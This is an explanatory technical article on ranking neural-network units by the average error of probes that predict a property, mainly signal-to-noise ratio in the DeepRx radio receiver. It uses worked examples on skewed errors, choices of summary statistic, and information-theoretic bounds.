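# Ranking Neural Network Units by Average Prediction Error, and Checking Whether a Few Inputs Decide the Ranking

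## Units, probes and the error on a single input

Ranking units by average prediction error is a method for locating information inside a trained neural network. Investigators choose a quantity whose true value they know for every input, train a second model to predict it from one part, or unit, of the network at a time, and rank the units from lowest average error to highest. Usually, most of the prediction errors are small and a minority are very large. When Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios*, applied the method to a neural radio receiver, about 31% of the test inputs accounted for over 80% of the total error. When errors are this uneven, the ranking may depend heavily on which inputs happened to be in the test set.

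### Units and their activations

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights, and passes a new set of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

A unit is any part of the network whose activations someone studies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the word only for parts that yield a single number, such as one neuron or a weighted sum of several neurons. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, use it for a neuron, a convolutional channel or an entire layer, and this wider sense applies from here on. A convolutional channel is the output of one small filter that slides across the whole input, so its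 activation is a grid of numbers. In the receiver that Tuononen and colleagues describe, the grid covers 14 time steps and 192 narrow frequency bands. One channel therefore produces 2,688 numbers for each received signal, and a layer of 64 channels produces 172,032. The method needs a second model because nobody can tell by eye whether so many numbers contain the signal's noise level.

### Probes

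That second model is a probe: it learns to predict a property of the input from a unit's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the simplest form. For a numerical property it is a weighted sum,

ŷ = W h + b

where h stands for the activations, ŷ for the predicted value, and W and b for numbers that training adjusts until the error on labelled examples is as small as possible. A probe can also be a neural network in its own right, as in the receiver study, where Tuononen and colleagues call the probe the explainer model and the studied network the performer model. Either way, the studied network does not change. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out, its training is already over, and it does nothing but supply activations to the probe.

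*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces probing to neuroscience experiments of the 2000s, in which researchers trained models to predict features of a stimulus from the activity it evoked in a brain region. Around 2016, several groups applied the idea to artificial networks. Much of the early work on language models predicted categories, such as a word's part of speech, and measured the share of correct predictions. A noise level is continuous, so the relevant measure is how far each prediction is from the true value.

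A probe that predicts well shows that the information can be extracted from the unit. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. Poor predictions may only mean that the probe is too weak to extract what the unit contains.

People rank units for several reasons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, list controlling a model's output, reducing its number of parameters, and gaining general scientific knowledge of the model. Another reason is debugging. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that probes exposed problematic behaviour that might not show in a network's overall loss and error. In the receiver, a channel with almost no information about the noise level looks like a candidate for removal, which Tuononen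 and colleagues suggested but did not try.

A ranking also depends on the probes used to produce it. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual language model, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They then gave different probes the top neurons from different rankings. In almost half of the combinations, the good rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one kind of probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than another kind did with its own preferred ranking. The receiver study ranked units by a different procedure, but the same problem applies. If unit A gets a stronger probe than unit B, the difference between their errors reflects the quality of the probes as well as the content of the units. The comparison therefore requires the same probe design and training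 procedure for all units of a kind.

### The error on one input

The property in the receiver study is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each increase of 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. At −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal, and at 25 dB the signal has about 316 times the power of the noise.

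Write y_i for the true SNR of input i, and ŷ_iu for the value that the probe on unit u predicts for that input. The per-input error is the squared difference:

e(i,u) = (y_i − ŷ_iu)²

If the true SNR is 12 dB and the probe predicts 9 dB, the squared error is 9 dB². If the probe predicts 2 dB, the squared error is 100 dB². The second miss is a little over three times as large as the first but counts about eleven times as much. The inputs must be held out of training, because a probe can memorise its training examples.

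The mean squared error (MSE) of a unit is the average of its per-input errors over all N inputs:

MSE(u) = [e(1,u) + e(2,u) + … + e(N,u)] / N

Tuononen and colleagues give the two quantities separate readings. A local interpretation concerns one input: how well the probe on this unit predicts the SNR of this signal. A global interpretation concerns the whole dataset and comes from aggregating the local ones, in their case by averaging. Since the average is a sum divided by a fixed number, every input has a definite share in it:

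share of input i = e(i,u) / [e(1,u) + e(2,u) + … + e(N,u)]

The shares add up to one. If all inputs counted equally, each would have a share of 1/N.

In an invented example with six signals, the probe on unit A misses the SNR by 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 12 dB. The squared errors are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 144, which sum to 155 and give an MSE of 25.8 dB². The sixth signal contributes 93% of that sum. The MSE is correct as a global statement about unit A, but it poorly describes the error on any of the six signals.

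### Skew, outliers and influential inputs

The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them. For unit A the mean is 25.8 and the median is 2.5. A mean above the median is typical of right skew, in which most values are low and a smaller number of larger values raise the mean. Squared errors cannot be negative but can be large, so some right skew is normal.

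A heavy tail is a stronger condition. Very large values become rare so slowly that larger samples keep producing new extremes, which can dominate the sum. The receiver's errors cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense if the probe's predictions stay within the range of SNRs in the data, −10 to 25 dB, because no error can then exceed 35 dB and no squared error can exceed 1,225 dB². Tuononen and colleagues use "long-tailed" to mean that a fairly small part of the data accounts for most of the total.

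An outlier is a value that lies far from the others. An influential input is one whose removal noticeably changes a conclusion, here a unit's score or the order of the units. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose unit B's probe is off by 3 or 4 dB on each of the six signals, giving an MSE of 12.5 dB², so B ranks above A. The sixth signal is an outlier among A's errors, and it is influential because removing it reverses the ranking. Without it, A's MSE drops to 2.2 dB² and B's to 11.8 dB², so A ranks first.

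Suppose that a seventh signal is corrupt and both probes miss it by 20 dB. The signal is an outlier for both units and greatly raises both averages, but it does not change the units' order because it adds the same 400 dB² to each sum. When two units are nearly tied, however, an input with ordinary squared errors, say 4 dB² for one unit and 16 dB² for the other, can be enough to put one ahead, and a search for extreme values alone would miss that input.

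### The error of a predictor that ignores the unit

An MSE of 25.8 dB² means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov raises the same question about a probing score of 87.8: is that high or low? For a squared error the natural comparison is a predictor that ignores the unit altogether and outputs the same number c every time. Its average error is

average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (mean of y − c)²

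The second term is zero when c equals the mean, so the best such predictor, called the constant baseline, always outputs the mean. Its MSE is the variance of the property.

For a quantity spread evenly between two limits, the variance is the squared width of the range divided by 12. The SNRs in the receiver study run from −10 to 25 dB. Tuononen and colleagues do not state how the values are distributed within that range, but the 2025 follow-up lists a uniform distribution over the same range for its own simulations. On that assumption the mean is 7.5 dB and the baseline is

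35² / 12 ≈ 102 dB²

which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10.1 dB. The follow-up's data offer a check. One group of 38,373 simulated signals has an SNR of 7.50 ± 10.10 dB, and if the second figure is a standard deviation, its square is 102. A unit whose probe reaches an MSE of 102 dB² has given no evidence of containing any information about SNR. At a quarter of the baseline, about 25.5 dB², the typical miss has halved to about 5 dB.

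Even this uninformative predictor has right-skewed squared errors. Its absolute errors are uniformly distributed from 0 to 17.5 dB, so its squared errors have a median of about 77 dB², a mean of 102 dB² and a maximum of 306 dB². Right skew can therefore appear without a heavy tail, faulty data or any information in the unit.

The baseline depends on the property and the dataset, so each new property needs its own. Tuononen and colleagues repeated the receiver analysis in 2025 with delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the echoes of a radio signal arrive. In their simulations it ranged uniformly from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, so the constant baseline is 290²/12, or about 7,008 ns². Their probes did poorly for every unit. Error on the training data kept falling, but error on new data levelled off or rose, and the predictions gathered around the mean delay spread. Sorting those units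 by MSE would still have produced a ranking, but with little or no evidence to support it.

### The table of errors

The per-input errors form a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The following table gives the errors, in dB², for the six invented signals. It adds a unit C, whose probe predicts 7 or 8 dB whatever the signal, and a column for the constant baseline.

| Input | True SNR (dB) | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Always 7.5 dB |
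|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 1 | 9 | 225 | 210.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 72.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 64 | 72.25 |
| 6 | 22 | 144 | 16 | 225 | 210.25 |
| **Mean** | 7.5 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 99.3 | 96.25 |
| **Median** | 7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 64 | 72.25 |

The usual ranking uses only the row of means and puts B first, A second and C last. The rows above it show that A has the smallest error on five of the six signals and that C does no better on average than a constant prediction. C's largest errors are on the signals with the lowest and highest SNR, where a prediction near the mean SNR is bound to be far off.

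The comparison works only if every unit has an error for the same inputs. For one 64-channel layer of the receiver and a test set of roughly 3,200 signals, the table of errors has about 205,000 entries. At eight bytes each, they take up less than two megabytes, so there is little reason to store only the averages.

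## Measuring every unit on every input

Filling in the table of errors takes at least one trained probe per unit. In practice it takes many more, because a fair test measures the error on each input with a probe that was not trained on that input.

1. Freeze the studied network. Its weights stay fixed, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a group of inputs during training, switches to stored averages. Otherwise an input's activations would depend on which other inputs ran alongside it.
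2. Run every input through the network and record the unit's activations, together with the input's identifier and the true value of the property.
3. Split the inputs at random into equal parts, called folds. Use the same split for every unit.
4. For each unit, train a probe on all the folds but one and predict the property for the remaining fold. Repeat until each fold has had its turn. Keep the architecture, training settings and stopping rule the same for all units.
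5. Repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that determine the probe's random starting weights.
6. Save every prediction with its input, unit, fold and seed.

Steps 3 and 4 are called cross-validation. Each input is in the left-out fold exactly once, so every unit has an error on every input, computed with a probe that wasn't trained on that input.

Researchers commonly stop training when the error on data outside the training set stops improving. If they use the test fold for this, the measured errors will be too low, because they chose the stopping point using the same inputs. Setting aside part of the training folds to decide when to stop avoids the problem.

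For 32,000 signals, the activations of a 64-channel layer in the receiver take up about 22 gigabytes of storage at four bytes per number, so it is easier to process one channel at a time. The predictions take up much less space and are worth keeping alongside the squared errors, because squaring removes the sign of the error. A prediction 5 dB too high and one 5 dB too low both give a squared error of 25 dB².

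Repeating the training with several seeds helps to separate the difficulty of an input from the instability of the probe. For a single input, averaging over seeds gives

average of (y − ŷ)² = (y − average ŷ)² + variance of ŷ

If the true SNR is 12 dB and two seeds predict 9 and 11 dB, the squared errors are 9 and 1 dB², which average 5 dB². The error of the average prediction, 10 dB, accounts for 4 dB² of this, and the disagreement between the seeds accounts for the other 1 dB². An input that every seed mispredicts in the same way is hard for that unit and probe design. If the seeds disagree widely on an input, averaging their predictions would lower the error without changing the unit.

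### The receiver and its probes

A radio signal reaches the receiver distorted by echoes and mixed with noise. A conventional receiver first uses known symbols, called pilots, to estimate what the radio channel did to the signal. It then reverses the distortion and converts the result into bits, each with a degree of confidence. Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020), in *DeepRx*, replaced all these stages with one convolutional network and found that it outperformed traditional methods in simulations. They think the likely reason is that the network learned to exploit the limited set of values a data symbol can take.

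DeepRx takes the received signal, the pilots and a rough channel estimate as inputs, and its training rewards only correct bits. The SNR is neither an input nor a training target. If a probe can predict the SNR from a unit, the information was already in the received signal, and the network either passed it along or made it easier to extract.

Tuononen and colleagues trained a smaller version of DeepRx on signals from Sionna, Nvidia's software library for simulating radio links. Their probe resembles the receiver but ends in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, so it can reduce a grid of activations to one number.

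| | Studied network | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 5 | 4 |
| Channels per block | 64, 64, 32, 32, 32 | 64, 32, 32, 16 |
| Sizes of fully connected layers | none | 1,024, 256, 64, 1 |
| Output | confidence for each bit | SNR in dB |

A residual block adds its input back to its output, so information can bypass the operations inside it. Each block in the receiver twice applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. B1-PRE refers to the activations after the first ReLU in the first block, and B1-POST to those after the second.

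The probes trained on batches of 128 signals with a learning rate of 0.0001, and training stopped after 20 passes through the data without improvement. Training one probe per fold for each of the 64 channels in B1-PRE, with ten folds, required 640 runs. As a rough guide to the computing time, Tuononen and colleagues estimate that their later analysis of two other properties took about 144 hours on roughly one-seventh of an Nvidia A100, a high-end data-centre processor.

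Tuononen and colleagues also kept one data fold and repeated the training with ten seeds. Their appendix describes this as retraining the performer model, the receiver itself, but they probably mean the probes. Channel numbers have no fixed meaning across separately trained networks, so averaging channel 57 over ten receivers would mix unrelated channels. If the seeds applied only to the probes, the results show that probe training is stable, but not whether a newly trained receiver would produce the same pattern across layers.

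### Results for layers and channels

On average, the middle layers gave the lowest errors. The network computes each layer from earlier ones, so information about the SNR can only be lost along the way, apart from what bypasses a layer through the residual connections. The lower errors may therefore mean that the SNR has become easier to extract in the middle layers. The layers are also harder to compare because the first two blocks have 64 channels and the later ones 32, so their probes receive different amounts of data.

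Comparing channels within a layer avoids the size problem, because every probe receives a grid of the same size. Channels differed more than layers did, and in B1-PRE, channels 46 and 57 seemed to contain much less information about the SNR than the rest. Tuononen and colleagues compared channel 57 with channel 20, one of the more informative channels. The maximum, mean and deviation of the per-input errors were all about ten times higher for channel 57.

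The constant baseline has an MSE of about 102 dB². If channel 57's probe does no worse than that, channel 20's MSE is at most about a tenth of it, or 10 dB², which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 3 dB. The tenfold ratio is less informative about a typical signal, because large errors strongly affect all three statistics.

Tuononen and colleagues treat the accuracy of a probe as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The connection can be made exact in one direction. For a property spread uniformly over a range of width W, the mutual information in bits is at least

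log₂ W − ½ log₂(2πe × MSE)

With W = 35 dB and an MSE of 10 dB², the unit contains at least 1.4 bits of information about the SNR. One bit is enough to halve the range of possible values. At the baseline MSE of 102 dB², the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

They also tried to estimate mutual information directly, from the distances between neighbouring data points. The estimates were consistently low or zero, even after they compressed the activations to the directions that hold 95% of the variance. When they compressed the final layer's activations further, to between one and eleven dimensions, the estimates rose with the number of dimensions, and the calculation failed at ten or more. They concluded that the direct estimates were wrong, since the probes could predict the SNR. The bound above supports that reasoning,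 because accurate predictions on new inputs require information.

### How the error is distributed over the inputs

In their appendix, Tuononen and colleagues calculated how much of each unit's total error came from its largest 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 errors. For the channels of B1-PRE, the largest error typically made up about 1% of the total. The largest 1,000, which came from about 31% of the test inputs, made up over 80%.

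If all of the roughly 3,200 signals in the test set had equal error, each would account for 0.03% of the total. The largest error is about 30 times the average. The top 1,000 signals have, on average, at least nine times the error of the others. Whether an 80% share is abnormal depends on how uneven a sound probe's errors would be.

Tuononen and colleagues state that no single outlier dominates, but in the main text they attribute the skew to "a few instances" with a disproportionate effect on the averages. A thousand signals out of 3,200 is a large minority, so an investigator who expected a handful of corrupt recordings would be looking for the wrong thing.

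The 1% figure also limits how high the MSE of a typical channel in this layer can be. If the predictions stay between −10 and 25 dB, no squared error exceeds 1,225 dB². When the largest error is 1% of the total, the total is at most 122,500 dB², so the MSE over 3,200 signals is at most about 38 dB². That is well below the constant baseline, so the typical channel contains information about the SNR, even if its errors are skewed.

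Each cumulative share covers one channel's own largest errors, so the shares don't show whether the 1,000 worst signals for channel 20 are also the worst for channel 57. If they are, these signals may be difficult for any probe, but if they are mostly different, the channels have different weaknesses. The full table does show this, because it records which input produced each error.

### Why agreement between folds is not enough

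Tuononen and colleagues found reasonable standard deviations across the ten folds and concluded that the method is "not overly data-dependent". The folds support a narrower claim, that another random sample from the same simulator would give similar averages. A minority of inputs could still determine those averages, because a random split gives each fold a share of the hard inputs.

The variation can be small, as the receiver figures show. Suppose each fold holds 3,200 signals and 31% of all signals are hard, meaning their errors exceed some fixed level. A random fold then contains about 992 hard signals, give or take 26. If hard signals supply 80% of the error, this variation changes the fold's MSE by only about 2%. Removing the hard signals from every fold would lower the MSE by about 71%.

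The same can happen to a ranking. In another invented example, unit A has a squared error of 2 dB² on 90% of signals and 200 dB² on the 10% that are hard, for an MSE of 21.8 dB². Unit B has a squared error of 12 dB² on every signal. With 1,000 signals per fold, the number of hard signals averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so A's MSE has a standard deviation of about 1.9 dB² across folds. A would beat B only in a fold with 50 or fewer hard signals, which is about five standard deviations below the average. B will almost certainly rank first in all ten folds, although A is better on 90% of the signals and would rank first without the other 10%.

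Variation between folds is better at exposing a single extreme input than a group of influential inputs. Only one fold can contain the single input, and that fold's average will stand out if the input is extreme enough. The larger the group, the more evenly a random split spreads it across the folds, and the harder it is to detect.

The ten folds are also not fully independent. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so the probes learn from largely the same signals. Every signal also came from one simulator, so agreement between folds is no evidence that the results hold for recordings from real radio equipment. Tuononen and colleagues left tests on real-world data to future work.

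Repeating the measurement with different seeds has a similar limitation, because a new seed changes the probe's starting weights but not the test inputs. If the same 1,000 signals dominate the error each time, ten seeds can produce nearly identical averages that all depend on those signals.

### Probes for delay spread and speed

In 2025, Tuononen and colleagues applied the method to two more properties, delay spread and the speed of the transmitting device, and reported the results in an appendix to a longer paper. For delay spread, they trained probes on whole layers and on single channels. All the probes overfitted, and their predictions clustered around the mean. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the receiver's activations probably contain no meaningful information about delay spread, "at least not in a directly predictive form".

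The speed analysis covered two layers, one near the start of the network (B1-PRE) and one at the end (OUT-POST). Training error fell, but error on new data did not improve. In one large group of the simulated signals, speed averages 62 km/h with a spread of 36 km/h. If that spread is a standard deviation, a constant baseline that always predicts the mean speed has a mean squared error of about 1,295 (km/h)², which a probe would have to beat.

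They offer physical reasons for both failures. Speed shows up in a signal as a Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by movement. Conventional methods estimate this shift by combining measurements from tens of time slots, but DeepRx processes one half-millisecond slot at a time and keeps no information from earlier ones. Even at 330 Hz, the largest Doppler shift in the simulations, the signal's phase changes by only about 0.17 of a cycle in that time, so a single noisy slot may contain too little evidence of speed.

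Their explanation for delay spread is less complete. The simulated signal has a bandwidth of 5.76 MHz, so it cannot separate echoes that arrive less than about 174 nanoseconds apart. They convert this into an uncertainty of about 50 nanoseconds. If that uncertainty carried over directly to the delay spread, a good probe could still reach an MSE of about 2,500 ns², against a constant baseline of 7,008 ns². Limited resolution would then explain imprecise predictions, but not why the probes predicted values close to the mean. They claim only that the limit "likely contributes".

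The receiver still works well on signals with different delay spreads. Tuononen and colleagues suggest that it may compensate for the echoes without computing their delay spread. Alternatively, the activations may reflect the delay spread in a form that these probes could not learn from the available data.

### Telling an uninformative unit from a failed probe

The score often can't distinguish an uninformative unit from a probe that failed to find the unit's information. A probe can do no better than predict the mean when the unit is uninformative. A probe that misses information will often predict close to the mean too, because nothing else it has learned works on new inputs.

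A probe that uses a weighted sum of activations can fail completely even when the activations determine the SNR. Suppose a unit has two activations, each equal to +1 or −1. The SNR is 20 dB when their signs match and −5 dB when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither activation alone helps predict the SNR, so the best weighted sum gives both a weight of zero and always predicts 7.5 dB. Its MSE is 156 dB², the same as the constant baseline. A probe that can multiply the two activations predicts the SNR perfectly.

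Training curves, which plot the error on the training data and on new data after each pass, help narrow down the cause. If both errors stay near the baseline, the probe has failed even to memorise its examples. The learning rate may be wrong, the activations may be badly scaled, or the unit may produce the same output for every input. If the training error falls but the error on new data does not, as with delay spread, the probe is large enough to fit the data but has learned patterns specific to the training examples.

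A probe as large as the receiver study's can easily overfit in this way. If nothing shrinks the grid, the last residual block passes 16 × 14 × 192 = 43,008 numbers to a layer of 1,024, which requires about 44 million weights. Tens of thousands of training signals constrain that many weights only weakly. Training a much smaller probe can help, as can training the same probe on increasing amounts of data. If the error on new signals falls below the baseline and keeps falling as the training set grows, the unit does contain information and the earlier probe had too few training examples.

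A plot of predicted against true values shows more than the MSE. The points lie close to the diagonal for a good probe and form a horizontal band for one that predicts roughly the mean on every input. Intermediate cases are common, such as a probe that follows the diagonal up to 10 dB and flattens above that level because the unit is informative over only part of the range. Some flattening is normal even for a good probe, because predictions closer to the mean have lower expected error when the true value is uncertain.

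The most useful comparison is a probe trained on the raw input. The network computes all its activations from that input, so no unit can contain more information about the property than the input does. If the raw-input probe succeeds where the unit's probe fails, the network has either discarded the information by that point or made it harder to read. If both probes fail, the unit's poor score is not evidence about the unit. A conventional signal-processing estimate from the same signals could then show whether the property is recoverable at all.

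Tuononen and colleagues report no probe trained on the raw input in either study. Without one, the poor results for delay spread and speed cannot confidently be attributed to the receiver's activations. For the SNR, it is unclear how much of the probes' success depended on the network's processing and how much the same probe could have achieved from the received signal alone.

Channels 46 and 57 are a different case, because probes of the same design did well on other channels in the layer. The method therefore probably didn't fail in general, but it may still have failed on those two channels. For example, if their activations are very small, a learning rate that suits the other channels may be too low for them. Tuononen and colleagues rescaled every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for a separate analysis that grouped signals by their activation patterns. Doing the same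 before training the probes would test this explanation with little extra work, and is worth trying before anyone follows up the proposal to remove the two channels.

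## Choosing a number to summarise each unit

The mean is only one way to turn a unit's column of errors into a score, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose unit A has a squared error of 1 dB² on nine signals and 41 dB² on the tenth, while unit B has 3 dB² on all ten. A's probe then misses the SNR by 1 dB nine times and by 6.4 dB once, while B's misses by 1.7 dB every time.

The table shows nine summaries of these errors. The relative error is calculated assuming that the ten SNRs have the same variance as the receiver data, about 102 dB².

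| Summary | Formula | Question | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | sum of e / N | What squared error should one expect on a new signal? | 5 | 3 | B |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | sum of √e / N | How many decibels off is the probe on average? | 1.54 | 1.73 | A |
| Median | middle value of e | What is the error on a middling signal? | 1 | 3 | A |
| Trimmed mean | mean of e without the lowest and highest 10% | What is the mean apart from the extremes? | 1 | 3 | A |
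| Geometric mean | exp(mean of ln e) | What is the typical error if ratios matter, not differences? | 1.45 | 3 | A |
| Relative error | MSE / variance of y | How much of the baseline error remains? | 0.049 | 0.029 | B |
| Average rank | mean of the unit's place on each input | How high does the unit usually place? | 1.1 | 1.9 | A |
| Share of wins | share of inputs with a lower e than the other unit | How often is this unit the better one? | 90% | 10% | A |
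| 95th percentile | smallest value that at least 95% of errors do not exceed | How bad are the bad cases? | 41 | 3 | B |

Squaring the misses gives the tenth signal 82% of A's total error. If the misses are left in decibels, its share is 42% and A ranks first. If each miss is raised to some other power before averaging, A ranks first for powers below about 1.3 and B for powers above that.

Either order can be right, depending on the loss. B is better if the loss grows with the square of the error, because its expected loss is 3, compared with 5 for A, but A is better for getting the closer of the two estimates as often as possible. Most rankings are meant to show which unit contains more information about the SNR, and that aim doesn't determine which loss to use.

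The result also depends on the size of the one large miss. If A's tenth squared error were 20 dB², a miss of 4.5 dB, A would also have the lower mean, and only the 95th percentile would still rank B first.

### Weaknesses of the nine summaries

The MAE is less sensitive than the MSE to a few large errors, but it counts one 10 dB error the same as ten 1 dB errors. This weighting is wrong wherever a large error does disproportionate harm.

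Dividing the MSE by the constant baseline's MSE makes it easier to read but can't change the order of units tested on the same inputs, because they share the same divisor. One minus this ratio is the coefficient of determination, R². Dividing each squared error by the baseline's squared error on the same input, and then averaging, is fragile because a few inputs near the mean can dominate the result. For example, a signal at 7.6 dB is only 0.1 dB from the mean SNR, so its baseline error is 0.01 dB², and an ordinary miss of 1 dB gives a ratio of 100.

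The median stays the same however large the errors above it become. Ranking units by median error can also give a different order from comparing them input by input. If one unit has errors of 1, 3 and 9 dB² on three input signals and another has 0, 5 and 8 dB² on the same signals, the first has the lower median, but the second has the smaller error on two of the three.

A trimmed mean requires an arbitrary choice of how much to trim. Trimming each unit's own largest errors also means that different units are scored on different inputs.

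The geometric mean is sensitive to very small errors. If B's probe happened to predict one of the ten signals with an error of 0.04 dB, B's geometric mean would fall from 3 to 1.41 dB², just below A's. If the probe predicted even one signal exactly, B's geometric mean would be zero.

Average rank depends on which other units are in the comparison. If we add nine units with a squared error of 4 dB² on every signal, A still places first on nine signals but drops to eleventh on the last, for an average of 2.0. B's average stays at 1.9, so B is now ahead, although neither unit's errors have changed.

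The share of wins avoids this problem by comparing two units at a time, but it may not produce a ranking. If three units have errors of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on the same three signals, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three signals. Like average rank, the share of wins doesn't take into account how large the differences are.

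A high percentile depends on few data points. With ten signals, the 95th percentile is the largest error and the 90th is the second largest. Using the 90th percentile would give A a score of 1 and rank it first.

### Reading the error as information

The lower bound that linked channel 20's MSE to mutual information has a short derivation, which shows an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

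Mutual information is the entropy of the property, h(Y), minus the average entropy that remains once the activations a are known:

I(Y; a) = h(Y) − average of [−ln p(y | a)]

Here p(y | a) is the true probability density of the property given the activations, which nobody knows. Any model q(y | a) can take its place. The average of −ln q is at least as large as the average of −ln p, because the gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. Therefore

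I(Y; a) ≥ h(Y) − average of [−ln q(y | a)]

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov and notes that it gives a usable estimate when the entropy of the predicted variable is known. In a simulation, this entropy is known because the investigator chooses the distribution of the SNR. The bound is exact only when q matches the true distribution, as the proof in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows.

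Now let q be a Gaussian centred on the probe's prediction ŷ, with the same variance σ² for every input:

average of [−ln q] = ½ ln(2πσ²) + MSE / (2σ²)

The value of σ² that makes this smallest is the MSE itself, which gives

I(Y; a) ≥ h(Y) − ½ ln(2πe × MSE)

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density is exp(−|y − ŷ| / b) / (2b), where b sets the width, so

average of [−ln q] = ln(2b) + MAE / b

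The best width is b = MAE, and the bound becomes

I(Y; a) ≥ h(Y) − [1 + ln(2 × MAE)]

Choosing between MSE and MAE therefore also means choosing between two models of the errors. If the MAE divided by the square root of the MSE is below about 0.76, the Laplace model gives the higher and therefore better bound. This ratio is 0.69 for unit A and 1 for unit B.

The next table gives the bounds in bits, assuming that the ten errors are representative of a large dataset in which the SNR is uniform over 35 dB. It also includes two more flexible models.

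| Predictive model | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one width for all signals | 1.92 | 2.29 |
| Laplace, one width for all signals | 2.06 | 1.89 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, one narrow and one wide | 2.38 | 2.29 |
| Gaussian with the right width for each signal | 2.81 | 2.29 |

The mixture for A puts 90% of its weight on a variance of 1 dB² and 10% on a variance of 41 dB². A second variance doesn't help for B, because all its errors are the same size. B ranks first under the Gaussian model, but A ranks first under the mixture, which fits A's occasional large errors. All the entries are lower bounds, so this doesn't prove that A contains more information, but it does show that B's lead under the Gaussian model may come from fitting the wrong distribution to A.

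In the last row, the probe would have to predict its own expected error as well as the SNR, which is possible only if the activations show which signals are hard. The geometric mean of the expected squared errors then replaces the MSE in the bound. This is a better reason to use the geometric mean than robustness, but it applies only if the probe can predict its expected error on new inputs.

### Information that a probe can use

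Mutual information has no limit on the computation needed to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced it with a quantity that depends on who is looking. They start from a predictive family V, the set of models an observer can use. Each model outputs a probability distribution for the property, either from the activations or from an empty input, written ∅. The usable information is

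I_V(a → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | a)

where H_V(Y | a) is the lowest average of −log f[a](y) that any model f in the family can reach, and H_V(Y) is the same with the empty input. If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about its subject as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption increases the usable information, although no processing can increase the mutual information. This distinction would explain why probes did better on the receiver's middle layers than on earlier ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a case in which a representation encodes a property so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

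Xu and colleagues show that familiar error measures are special cases. If the family consists of Gaussians with a fixed variance of ½, then −ln f is the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information is the constant baseline minus the MSE. Fixing the width of a Laplace distribution instead gives the same result for absolute errors. If the width of the Gaussian can vary, but not from one input to the next, the usable information in bits is

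½ log₂(baseline MSE / MSE)

This is 2.18 bits for A, 2.54 bits for B, and exactly zero for a unit no better than the baseline. Halving the MSE adds half a bit, so the tenfold gap between channels 20 and 57 in the receiver would be about 1.7 bits. The values for A and B are about 0.25 bits higher than the Gaussian bounds on mutual information, because assuming a Gaussian overstates the uncertainty of a uniformly distributed SNR.

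A score in bits also allows comparisons between properties. An MSE in dB² can't be compared directly with one in ns², but usable information about either property is measured in bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this common scale as the framework's key strength.

Usable information is defined using the best model in the family, so a poorly trained probe understates it. Xu and colleagues also bound the estimation error for a finite dataset. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more complex families, so a large probe can find more information but needs more data to measure it reliably.

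Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the idea to single inputs. Their pointwise information compares the density that two models give to the true value y, one with access to the input x and one without:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Its average over all inputs is the usable information, just as the receiver study's global interpretation is the average of its local interpretations. Individual values can be negative even though the average can't.

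If a signal's SNR is 10.1 dB from the mean, its baseline error is 102 dB². Under the Gaussian model with one width, each of A's good predictions for such a signal is worth about 2.75 bits, while the tenth is worth −3.0 bits. In the tenth prediction, A's probe is off by 6.4 dB and the constant prediction by 10.1 dB, so the unit improved the prediction. The information is negative because the model's standard deviation is only 2.2 dB, which makes a miss of 6.4 dB extremely improbable. A negative value can therefore reflect overconfidence as well as a poor prediction.

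Ethayarajh and colleagues studied text classifiers and found that some examples with low values were mislabelled. For one large dataset of sentence pairs, the correlations between different models' measures of example difficulty were above 0.80. For a grammar dataset with less usable information, they were between 0.40 and 0.65. So when a unit contains little information, per-input scores from one probe may not carry over to another.

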